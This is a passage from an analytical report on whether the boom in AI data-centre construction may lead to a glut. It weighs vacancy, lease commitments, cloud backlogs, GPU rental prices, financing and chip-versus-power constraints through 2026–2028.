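There was no such warning in official plans. In October 2023 the government set a target of 300 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ calculations a second) of national computing capacity by 2025, when the country had about 200. The planned additions equalled half of existing capacity over about two years, which would have looked modest for a growing industry.

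Much of the surplus was also the wrong kind of capacity. Many centres were in remote regions with cheap power, too far from users for services that need quick responses. Some had mixtures of chips that were hard to combine for training, and some builders had little experience of running AI systems. Chinese AI companies meanwhile struggled to get enough of Nvidia's best chips. A ratio in megawatts, or even in exaflops, does not distinguish between capacity at a badly equipped centre in Inner Mongolia and capacity at a good one near Shanghai.

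### The false alarm of 2025

On 21 February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts in the United States. A month later they reported that the company had abandoned about 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. They attributed the cuts to an oversupply relative to Microsoft's own forecast of demand, and many investors took the cuts as a sign that the AI boom was ending.

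CBRE published its record figures for the end of 2024 on 26 February, five days after the first note. A forecaster that week therefore had both the highest U/K in the series and evidence that one of the world's largest tenants was withdrawing. The 2 GW equalled nearly a third of the capacity under construction in CBRE's primary markets, although some of it was outside those markets.

No glut followed. TD Cowen itself reported that Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up. In October, Microsoft told investors that it was short of capacity and expected to remain so until at least the middle of 2026. Tenants in the markets CBRE tracks absorbed 38% more capacity in 2025 than in 2024. The analysts seem to have had their facts right, but Microsoft's plans were a poor guide to demand across the market, partly because OpenAI was moving some of its future computing from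 Microsoft to other suppliers.

Developers slowed down for a time. The amount of capacity they started building in each half-year can be roughly estimated by adding the change in capacity under construction to the change in existing capacity. On that measure, they started about 3.7 GW in the second half of 2024, only 0.1 GW in the first half of 2025, 2.0 GW in the second half of 2025 and 3.0 GW in the first half of 2026.

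The near-halt may partly reflect CBRE's revision of its figures in mid-2025. CBRE blamed permits, zoning and power for keeping projects in planning, and some developers may also have hesitated after the news about Microsoft. U/K fell from 0.92 to 0.64 while CBRE's data showed no weakening in demand, so the ratio's fall was no better a guide to the market's direction than its earlier rise.

### Published forecasts of vacancy and occupancy

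Brokers have sometimes predicted vacancy directly from construction figures, with mixed results. In mid-2016, CBRE warned that new supply would weigh on Dallas for 18 months. Dallas had 49 MW under construction, very little of it leased, and 20.5% of its existing space was empty. By the end of 2017 vacancy was about 20.3%, so the market stayed weak but didn't get worse. In the same report, CBRE warned that Chicago, with 4.3% vacancy and a smaller pipeline, might run short of space. Instead, Chicago's vacancy doubled to about 8.9% by the end of 2017.

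The forecast for 2022 was wrong in the opposite direction. *Metaverse, Cloud Services Demand Drives Historic Data Center Leasing in 2021* (Gerrity, 2022) reported that CBRE expected tenants in tight markets to have more options in 2022 because 728 MW was under construction. Vacancy instead fell from 7.2% to 3.2%. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H2 2022* (2023) reports that absorption rose by 39%, while shortages of power and equipment slowed building.

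Since then CBRE has mostly predicted that vacancy would stay low, and it has been right. Its construction forecasts have been less accurate. At the end of 2025, CBRE expected no new record for capacity under construction in 2026, but the total passed the old record by June.

Goldman Sachs made the best-known forecast that the market would tighten and then ease. In February 2025 its analysts expected worldwide data-centre occupancy to rise from about 85% in 2023 to a peak of more than 95% in late 2026, then fall from 2027 as new buildings opened and growth in AI demand slowed. The predicted rise fits the tightening in CBRE's markets, though Goldman's worldwide measure isn't directly comparable. It's too early to check the predicted fall, but JLL's forecast of near-zero vacancy in North America through 2028 contradicts it, at least for that region.

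Capacity under construction can't settle the disagreement, because a forecaster also has to judge whether demand will grow as fast as supply and how many tenants are already waiting. If additions are the same proportion of capacity under construction as they were over the past year, supply in CBRE's primary markets will grow from 10.9 GW in mid-2026 to about 14.8 GW in mid-2027. Extending past growth gives 14.6 GW. Both figures imply growth of about 35%.

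## Do leases and prices show whether demand is real?

Brokers respond to worries about overbuilding by saying that nearly all the capacity under construction already has a user. JLL counted 66 GW under construction in North America in mid-2026, and Steele reports that 95% of it was pre-committed, meaning that a tenant had leased it or the owner planned to use it. If all 66 GW opened and only the uncommitted capacity, roughly 3.3 GW, stayed empty, vacancy would rise from 1% to about 3%.

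In CBRE's eight primary markets, tenants had leased 80% of the space under construction. If they take that space and nobody leases the rest, vacancy in those markets would reach about 9% once all the new space has opened, compared with 42% if demand stayed flat. The leases therefore make a large glut of empty buildings unlikely if the tenants can pay.

### What pre-commitment covers

JLL's 95% includes 28 GW of self-builds, which count as committed by definition. Their owners don't have to find tenants, but they can overestimate their own needs. The other 38 GW is for lease, and tenants have signed for 91% of it, all but 3.3 GW. GlobeSt (2026) reported that 92% of the 35 GW under construction at the end of 2025 was pre-committed. About 21 GW of that was for lease, and the same calculation shows that tenants had signed for 87% of it. Leasing has more than kept up with a near-doubling of construction,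 which is evidence against the kind of speculative building that preceded the 2019 rise in Northern Virginia's vacancy.

A lease records what a tenant expected when it signed. Most tenants now signing with North American landlords are contracting for space that will open in 2028, so they have to guess how much computing their customers will want then and for many years afterwards. Commitments give little protection against a glut if many buyers make the same mistake. In shipping, every vessel in the 2008 order book had a committed buyer, and the fleet still outgrew trade by a quarter. Commitments mainly determine who loses money in a glut, since a tenant with no work for its chips still owes the rent.

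### If the tenants fail

If the tenants for a tenth of the capacity JLL counts as committed went bankrupt before moving in, uncommitted capacity would rise by 6.3 GW, from 3.3 to about 9.6 GW. If all of it stayed empty, vacancy across North America would reach about 9% once everything under construction had opened.

Self-builds have no tenants, so those 6.3 GW would have to come from the 34.7 GW of leased space and would make up 18% of it. By coincidence, JLL attributes the same share of 2026 tenant demand to the two riskiest kinds of customer. Neoclouds, younger cloud companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips, account for 11%, and companies that only develop AI for 7%. If these customers hold the same share of leases on unfinished buildings, the example describes what would happen if all of them failed.

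This would be an extreme event, but the 18% understates how much depends on such companies. Hyperscalers make up 59% of tenant demand, and they lease some of their space to serve AI companies, as Oracle does for OpenAI at Abilene. BloombergNEF also tracked contracts, possibly worth more than $100 billion, in which hyperscalers rented computing from neoclouds over six months. A neocloud's ability to pay rent may therefore depend on Microsoft, whose need for the chips may depend on OpenAI.

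Steele reports that lenders already charge 2 to 3 percentage points more on loans for buildings leased to tenants without a strong credit rating than for those leased to top-rated hyperscalers. CBRE (2026) warns that some landlords lease large amounts of space to tenants rated below investment grade, while others accept only the largest technology companies, and that a slowdown would expose the difference. CBRE nevertheless raised its forecast for the share of construction leased in advance in 2026 from 70% to 80%.

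A landlord that loses a tenant in a tight market can usually find another, as when Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up in 2025. But if many tenants failed at once, the most likely cause would be weak demand for AI, which would also discourage other companies from taking over their leases.

### Two totals of $1.3 trillion

*Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis report from October (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), gives two figures for data-centre leases signed so far that year. The subtitle gives $1.3 trillion of lease contracts, while the text gives slightly under $1 trillion of "binding / non-cancellable" leases. The larger figure presumably includes at least $300 billion of leases that tenants could still cancel or that depend on some condition, so the smaller figure is the better measure of firm demand.

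Company filings give a separate total of about $1.3 trillion for leases that have been signed but haven't started. Under American accounting rules, a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the landlord hands over the building. Until then, the tenant reports the promised payments in a footnote. In August 2026, Murugaboopathy's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* added up these payments for Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet and got $1.09 trillion. Sean's *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026) put the total at $1.304 trillion by late November. The total covers only these five companies, but it includes every lease that hasn't started, whatever year they signed it. Amazon's part also includes warehouses and aircraft.

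Both totals are less alarming than they look beside annual revenue, because they cover many years of payments. Oracle's $260 billion of future leases run for 15 to 19 years, or roughly $15 billion a year. The totals in the footnotes are also undiscounted, so a rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years appears as $15 billion, although it is worth about $9.7 billion today at a 6% discount rate.

Oracle warns that its leases may not match its customers' contracts in length or price. SemiAnalysis finds that large computing contracts most often last five years. A company that leases a building for 15 years to serve a customer with a five-year contract still needs customers for the remaining ten years.

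These totals do help predict when data centres will open. Microsoft expects its signed leases to start between its 2027 and 2034 financial years, and Meta expects its leases to start between late 2026 and 2036. A fall in new signings could therefore be an early sign of slower openings a couple of years later. It would do little to prevent a glut before then, because buildings already leased would keep opening.

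### Order books that depend on two companies

Cloud companies have also signed contracts with the customers who will use the computing. Their backlog is the value of what they have sold but not yet delivered. Sky News Arabia's *ما مدى واقعية تراكم طلبات بـ1.6 تريليون دولار في مجال الـAI؟* put the combined backlog of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle at more than $1.6 trillion in early 2026. The investment bank Jefferies estimated it at $2.34 trillion by the end of June, according to Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026). The latest figures in *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026) add up to $2.48 trillion.

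If these totals cover the same companies, the backlog grew by about 21% a quarter in the first half of the year and by 6% in the next quarter. New orders still exceeded deliveries, but by less. One quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a single contract can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

A backlog reacts slowly to weaker demand. Suppose a company has a backlog of $600 billion, delivers $40 billion of services a quarter and wins $100 billion of new orders. Its backlog grows by $60 billion, or 10%. If orders then fall by half, the backlog still grows by $10 billion. A forecaster can get an earlier signal by estimating new orders, which equal the change in the backlog plus the revenue that came out of it. Delays in finishing data centres also raise a backlog, because the company can't deliver what it has sold.

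The bigger weakness is that the backlogs depend heavily on two customers. A chart by the market commentator Oguz Erkan, which *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* reproduces, attributes about $785 billion of the four backlogs to OpenAI and $330 billion to Anthropic, together 45% of the total. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog. These are outside estimates because the companies don't publish the full split, although Microsoft disclosed in early 2026 that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its backlog. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Anthropic would have to more than triple its own commitments to make up the difference.

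Contracts also vary in how firm they are. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) describes a tracker that counts signed contracts for AI computing at face value, including optional maximums. It lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion as non-cancelable. Some of those deals require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount of computing whether or not it uses it. OpenAI has $730.4 billion of contracts, mostly without published cancellation terms. SemiAnalysis describes SpaceX deals that a customer can cancel with 90 days' notice.

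Adding these contracts to the lease totals would count some data centres twice. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe's lease to Oracle and Oracle's contract with OpenAI cover the same buildings.

### The price of an hour on a chip

Rental prices reflect actual use more closely than any lease does. They are quoted in dollars per GPU-hour, the cost of using one graphics processing unit (the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) for an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) introduced a public index for one-year rentals of the H100. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies each month, takes the middle half of the prices they report, and checks it against transactions. The index rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

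SemiAnalysis chose one-year contracts because their prices respond fastest to changes in demand. AI companies sign for four or five years to secure huge clusters, but smaller customers, and large ones that have run short of compute, turn to the one-year market. Prices for on-demand chips, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, change less often. Providers usually keep the list price fixed and let the number of idle chips vary, so availability is a better early signal there than price.

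SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a second index, which combines prices from many clouds and marketplaces with survey data. That index slipped from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the contract price rose 38%. On-demand H100s had been sold out since February, but list prices rose only later. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

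Indexes for the newer B200 chip disagree even more. The data firm Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to Tunguz, a venture investor who links such jumps to new AI model releases. Digital Citizen, using figures from the rival firm Silicon Data, puts the price at just under $5 in January and $5.50 to $5.80 in August. An analyst could report that the price had more than doubled or risen by 10 to 20%, depending on the index and the dates.

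A falling price is also an unreliable warning of a glut. From early 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year H100 contracts fell by 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70. No glut followed, and vacancy in CBRE's main markets fell over the same period. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which lowers the value of old ones even when every chip is in use. In China, by contrast, rents for H100 servers fell by 58% and many new centres stood idle. To predict a glut, a forecaster would need to see prices fall for several generations of chip at once and unsold capacity rise. But even six-year-old A100s cost more in late October 2026 than in January, according to Asianet Newsable.

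Long contracts offer a hint of what buyers expect next. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared the yearly price per megawatt of computing in company disclosures:

| Length of contract | Price per MW a year |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million |
| 3 years (IREN) | over $20 million |
| 5 years (IREN, Nscale) | $9.7–18.7 million |

Building that megawatt costs $8.6 to $11.4 million a year, spread over five years. Nscale's five-year contracts average $13.45 million a year, or about $67 million in total. If the first year is worth the short-term price of $40 million, the other four average less than $7 million each, which would not cover the cost of building. At the highest five-year price, those four years average about $13 million each, which would cover it.

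So buyers seem to expect today's scarcity to ease, but the contracts don't show whether a glut will follow. Prices could also be lower on long contracts because chips lose value with age, some contracts may predate this year's price rise, and owners accept less for a long commitment that helps them borrow. Nvidia pays the highest five-year price, but it also has an interest in IREN's success because IREN buys its chips.

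Futures could eventually give a clearer forecast, because their prices show what traders expect to pay on a given date. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* reported plans for futures based on Silicon Data's prices. It also noted that two clusters with identical chips can deliver different amounts of work, and that many companies in the market own shares in the index provider.

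### Rationing and revenue

AI companies ration compute when they run short. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity wasn't keeping up with demand and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes subtler methods, such as sending easy questions to cheaper models or making a smaller model the default. Before a glut, companies would probably relax these limits and cut prices to fill idle chips. But they might do the same if better software made each answer cheaper to produce or a rival cut its prices first.

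Suppliers have so far reported a shortage. When the companies announced their results for the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's chief executive said it was still short of capacity, and Amazon's chief executive said he expected it to be unable to meet all demand in 2027 as well (both quoted in Tunguz, 2026). Such statements also help the companies justify their spending to shareholders.

AI companies' revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence of demand, because it comes from the customers on whom the whole chain of contracts depends. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September. It was still $50 billion two months later, about 20% below the company's internal target,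 according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*.

The newspaper blamed much of the stall on a weak reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, but that quarter ended just before the stall began. OpenAI and Anthropic have also cut prices on some models, which can hold revenue down while use grows.

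Annualised revenue is a rough measure. It is usually one month's sales multiplied by 12, so a good or bad month has a large effect. Reports in September had put OpenAI's figure at about $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites an explanation that the $70 billion included all sales through partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's figure. Business Today instead reports that investors applied a growth rate of 70% to a wrong starting figure. Either way, OpenAI's $50 billion and Anthropic's $65 billion don't measure quite the same thing.

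Two flat months at OpenAI are not evidence of a glut, because total demand for computing may have kept growing if its customers moved to Anthropic. But OpenAI is still bound by its own contracts, and CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* puts its commitments to buy computing by the end of the decade at about $750 billion. Spread over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. OpenAI can cover part of the difference by raising money, but it needs rapid growth to resume within a year or two. The stall is therefore more worrying as a sign of credit risk than as a sign of weak demand.

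### How early would each signal move?

No index of GPU rental prices has yet covered a worldwide glut, so nobody has measured these lead times. The lead times in the table are inferences from how the contracts work.

| Signal | Likely change before or during a glut | Likely timing | What else could cause it, or hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-committed share | Developers start more buildings without tenants | One to two years before those buildings open | Self-builds keep the share high |
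| New leases | Tenants sign for fewer gigawatts | About two years before openings slow | A shortage of suitable sites |
| AI companies' revenue | Growth falls behind growth in contracted computing | Up to two years before the capacity arrives | Competition, price cuts or a lack of chips |
| Rationing | Limits loosen and prices fall | Months before many chips stand idle | More efficient software |
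| On-demand availability | Sold-out chips become easy to rent | Weeks or months before contract prices fall | On-demand rentals are a small part of the market |
| One-year rental prices | Prices fall for old and new chips alike | As the surplus begins, perhaps years before vacancy rises | New chips lower the value of old ones |
| Cloud backlogs | Growth slows, then the total shrinks | After orders have already fallen | Late deliveries keep the total high |

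Revenue and new leases could give the longest warning, but they are the hardest to interpret. Rental prices come closest to showing a surplus, but by the time they do, another year or more of construction is already under way.

### Who pays for the construction

The buildout could also slow because companies run short of money, even if customers still want more computing. Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. In data up to early 2026, spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. Epoch AI calculated that if both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

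The five companies' combined spending exceeded their cash flow when Epoch AI had predicted it would. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that they spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and generated $542.9 billion, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. Epoch AI's dates for single companies were less accurate. It expected Alphabet's spending to exceed its cash flow in early 2027, but it already did in the third quarter of 2026.

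The spending may still be justified, since all five companies are profitable and growing businesses often borrow to invest. But crossing this line leaves them with less of a cushion. They had already cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so they can't free up much more cash that way. If both trends continued for another year, spending would exceed cash flow by about 40%, and lenders and shareholders would have to supply the difference.

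Lenders have been willing to lend so far. Steele reports that companies issued $250 billion of AI-related bonds in the first half of 2026, including $32 billion of high-yield bonds, which come from riskier borrowers. JLL expects data centres to need more than $700 billion of long-term loans over 30 months. Oracle is the most financially stretched of the five large companies. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) puts its capital spending at 174% of operating cash flow in the year to May.

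Suppliers have also begun to support their customers' borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic obtained more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips, without paying for them upfront:

1. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose.
2. That company buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's payments repay the loans.
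4. If Anthropic defaults, the chip designer Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Broadcom's support explains only part of the gap, because the cheaper debt is also repaid first. Google gives similar support at five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. It has promised to cover some of the rent if the tenant, a neocloud called Fluidstack, stops paying.

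Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, and the $4.5 billion that investors lent without Broadcom's support is good evidence for that. But guarantees from Google and Broadcom make pre-commitment a weaker sign of demand. A developer can report that Fluidstack has leased a building, and a lender can accept the lease, because Google guarantees it. Google and Broadcom earn more when Anthropic uses more TPUs, so they have a reason to support projects that an independent lender might refuse. In a slump, they would lose sales and have to honour their guarantees at the same time, as happened to equipment makers that had lent to telecoms carriers in the 1990s.

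### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) reported on 31 October that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen by more than 5.8% that month. CzechCrunch reports that Nvidia's shares lost 25.5% in November. After the news about OpenAI's revenue, Oracle's shares fell by 9.4% on 4 December, which left them 61% below their high of the past year.

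Share prices react faster than any other signal here, but they also give false alarms. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis noted that shares in neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius were near the bottom of their recent range while rental prices were soaring. By September Nebius's shares were up 150% since the start of the year. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells price data and helps arrange rentals. The autumn fall in share prices also has causes other than demand, including higher borrowing costs and, for Nvidia, allegations of chip smuggling.

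In late October, shares were falling while chip rents were still far above their January levels. Both can happen at once because shareholders care about profits over many years, which busy chips don't guarantee. Investors were still funding AI. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November, though OpenAI had to reduce its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion.

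Falling share prices can also make a later glut smaller, because a company with cheap shares and expensive debt will start fewer sites. Building takes a year or more, so most of the effect on openings would come in 2028. The data centres due in 2027 would still open, whatever the state of the market.

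## Can there be enough buildings and too few chips?

Computing needs both power and chips, and whichever is scarcer limits how much of it can happen:

usable compute = the smaller of what the powered halls can run and what the available chips can do

The data-centre pipeline measures only how many chips the buildings can hold. Suppose the halls have room for 10 million H100-equivalents but their owners have only 8 million. Then 8 million run, and opening another building adds no compute. If the owners had 12 million, 2 million would sit in storage, and another building would add compute.

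The rule applies to each company separately, so a mismatch may not show up in world totals. Suppose one company has halls for 2 million H100-equivalents but chips for only 1 million, and its rival has halls for 1 million and chips for 2 million. Together they have 3 million of each, but only 2 million can run unless one sells or lends to the other. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a mismatch at one of them can affect the whole market.

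### From gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts power into chips with this formula:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 allows for the rest of the server and for the site's other computing equipment. It comes from the design of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the Blackwell generation. Nvidia's specifications give each of those chips a maximum power of 1,200 watts, so 1 GW of IT power can run:

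1,000,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) = about 479,000 chips

Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, roughly 2.5 times as many as an H100, so the site has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 implies nearly the same compute per gigawatt. If the 1 GW were facility power, the site would have only about 400,000 chips at a peak PUE of 1.2.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. By the same formula, 1 GW could run about 820,000 of them, so Blackwell chips get nearly 50% more compute from the same power.

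OpenAI's figures show a similar trend. The company has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the corresponding compute at 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Compute per gigawatt therefore rose by roughly a third a year, from about 0.5 million to 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated the compute largely from the power, so this isn't an independent measurement of efficiency.

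A flat pipeline can therefore still add more compute each year than the last. Suppose builders open 10 GW every year, and each year's chips do 35% more per watt. If the first 10 GW adds 12 million H100-equivalents, the second adds 16 million and the third 22 million. Owners can also add compute without construction by putting new chips in old halls, if the cooling can handle denser racks.

H100-equivalents are based on specifications, and the gains in practice can be larger. NVIDIA (2025) reported that Blackwell did ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation in a SemiAnalysis benchmark of running AI models. Nvidia had an incentive to publicise its best result, but a gain so far above 50% suggests that H100-equivalents understate progress for some uses.

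### How the tightest limit has moved

A shortage of any one of several inputs can hold up chip production. Epoch AI tracks three of them. The first is advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs on which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes processors. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. The third is CoWoS, a TSMC packaging process that joins the processor and the memory.

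Packaging and HBM were the main limits in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* described HBM supply as limited but growing. By late 2025, the limit at Microsoft was buildings. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*).

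Later that November, NVIDIA said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". Both statements can be true, because customers may have rented every chip that was running while other chips could not be installed for lack of a building. Anyone who counted only chip sales would have overestimated the available compute.

By January 2026, however, cloud companies were telling TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. They wanted TSMC to build more factories, so they had a reason to play down their other problems.

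SemiAnalysis has changed its account of when chips became the tightest limit. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the industry was already "firmly" in a silicon shortage. In October, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that memory and logic chips would "possibly" become the main constraint in 2027–28. Chips and halls were probably about equally scarce throughout 2026, with some companies short of one and some short of the other.

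### Will chips be the limit in 2027 and 2028?

The case for a logic shortage rests on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which most new AI chips now use. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of its output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run these production lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC can't add lines quickly because it has to build cleanrooms first. In October 2026 Wei said demand was "still far above" what TSMC could supply, according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026).

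AI companies could get some wafers from phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones in 2026 would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. Each chip is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, so together they would equal about 3.5 million H100s, more than three-quarters of the computing power that the main chip designers sold in the last quarter of 2025. But they would also need packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

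Memory is harder to divert because HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory (DRAM). The ratio is approaching four with the newest generation, HBM4. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free 7% of DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of HBM demand.

*Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the market-research firm IDC now expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026. If we scale the estimate to a 14% fall, the freed memory equals about 45% of HBM demand. If manufacturers made HBM on the same wafers, they would get only a third as many bits, or about 15% more HBM. Chiam and colleagues also thought that memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10–15%, so much of this capacity may already have gone to AI.

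IDC estimates that multiyear supply agreements and locked-in AI orders absorb about half of all capacity for DRAM and flash memory, and Faisal reports that IDC expects no relief until late 2028. The estimate combines AI orders with long-term agreements, so it doesn't isolate AI's share. Prices are clearer evidence that other buyers are losing out. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5% in a year (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

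The Korean company SK hynix, which makes nearly half of the world's HBM, has said that demand for HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). The company expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 (SK hynix, 2026).

SK hynix's claim to be "effectively sold out" through 2029 includes orders still under discussion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). Signed long-term agreements cover a little more than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028, so nearly half may depend on orders that customers haven't signed. Customers who fear a shortage may also ask several suppliers for the same memory, much as data-centre developers file duplicate requests for power. SK hynix examines its customers' finances and supply chains before it expands,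 but memory makers have misjudged demand many times.

Manufacturers are also building quickly, which could end the shortage sooner than they predict. TSMC has nearly 20 plants in development and expects its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, the generation after 3-nanometre, to more than double in 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). It has also added a 3-nanometre plant that should start mass production in the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). The packaging bottleneck of 2023 is already easing. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC promised enough CoWoS packaging capacity to meet demand.

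Nvidia's lease guarantees are another reason to think that buildings may still be a problem. In August 2026 it guaranteed leases on nine buildings in Ohio with 4.25 GW of capacity for OpenAI, and could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI fails to pay. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, called land, power and building shells a priority for future financing deals. Nvidia would have less reason to take such risks if it expected plenty of powered halls for its chips. But it may also have wanted to help a large customer borrow, and the first guarantee takes effect only in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.

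A chip shortage looks likely in 2027, because new factories can add little supply before then. The evidence for a shortage in 2028 is stronger for memory than for logic, because TSMC's extra plants will be opening by then.

### Pairing chips with power

A forecaster can look for a mismatch by comparing the chips sold in one quarter with the powered capacity due in the next. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and use, but the lag may be getting shorter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that hyperscalers put Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

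Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a free database of sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and estimates the number of chips from their prices. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025, up from $38.9 billion a year earlier. Most estimates in the database could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They cover chips that are ready to install, so they would include the processors in Microsoft's storerooms.

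In the last quarter of 2025, these companies sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which covers the same five designers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of over 15 million H100-equivalents drawing over 10 GW, an average of about 670 watts each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* notes that the power figure excludes servers and buildings, so the factor of 1.74 still applies. With that average and factor, the quarter's chips would need 5.2 GW of IT power, or 3.8 GW if they were all as efficient as the Blackwell chips in the earlier example.

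Sites in Epoch AI's data-centre database opened 6.9 GW of IT power in the first eight months of 2026, or 2.6 GW a quarter. If the database covers 46% of new AI power, as it does of existing compute, about 5.6 GW opened worldwide each quarter. On that estimate, the supply of chips and buildings looks roughly balanced. But coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, which puts the worldwide total between 3.3 and 8.6 GW a quarter. That range is too wide to detect a surplus of buildings equal to a tenth of the total.

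Supply commitments extend the comparison into the future. These are Nvidia's promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity, and they reached $390 billion in October 2026. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule, with $203 billion due in the financial year that runs from early 2027 to early 2028. A rough conversion to power takes four steps:

1. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72–73% that year, so costs would be about 27.5% of revenue. Costs of $203 billion would support sales of about $740 billion.
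2. Data centres account for 93% of its sales, or about $690 billion.
3. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so these sales would fill about 26 GW.
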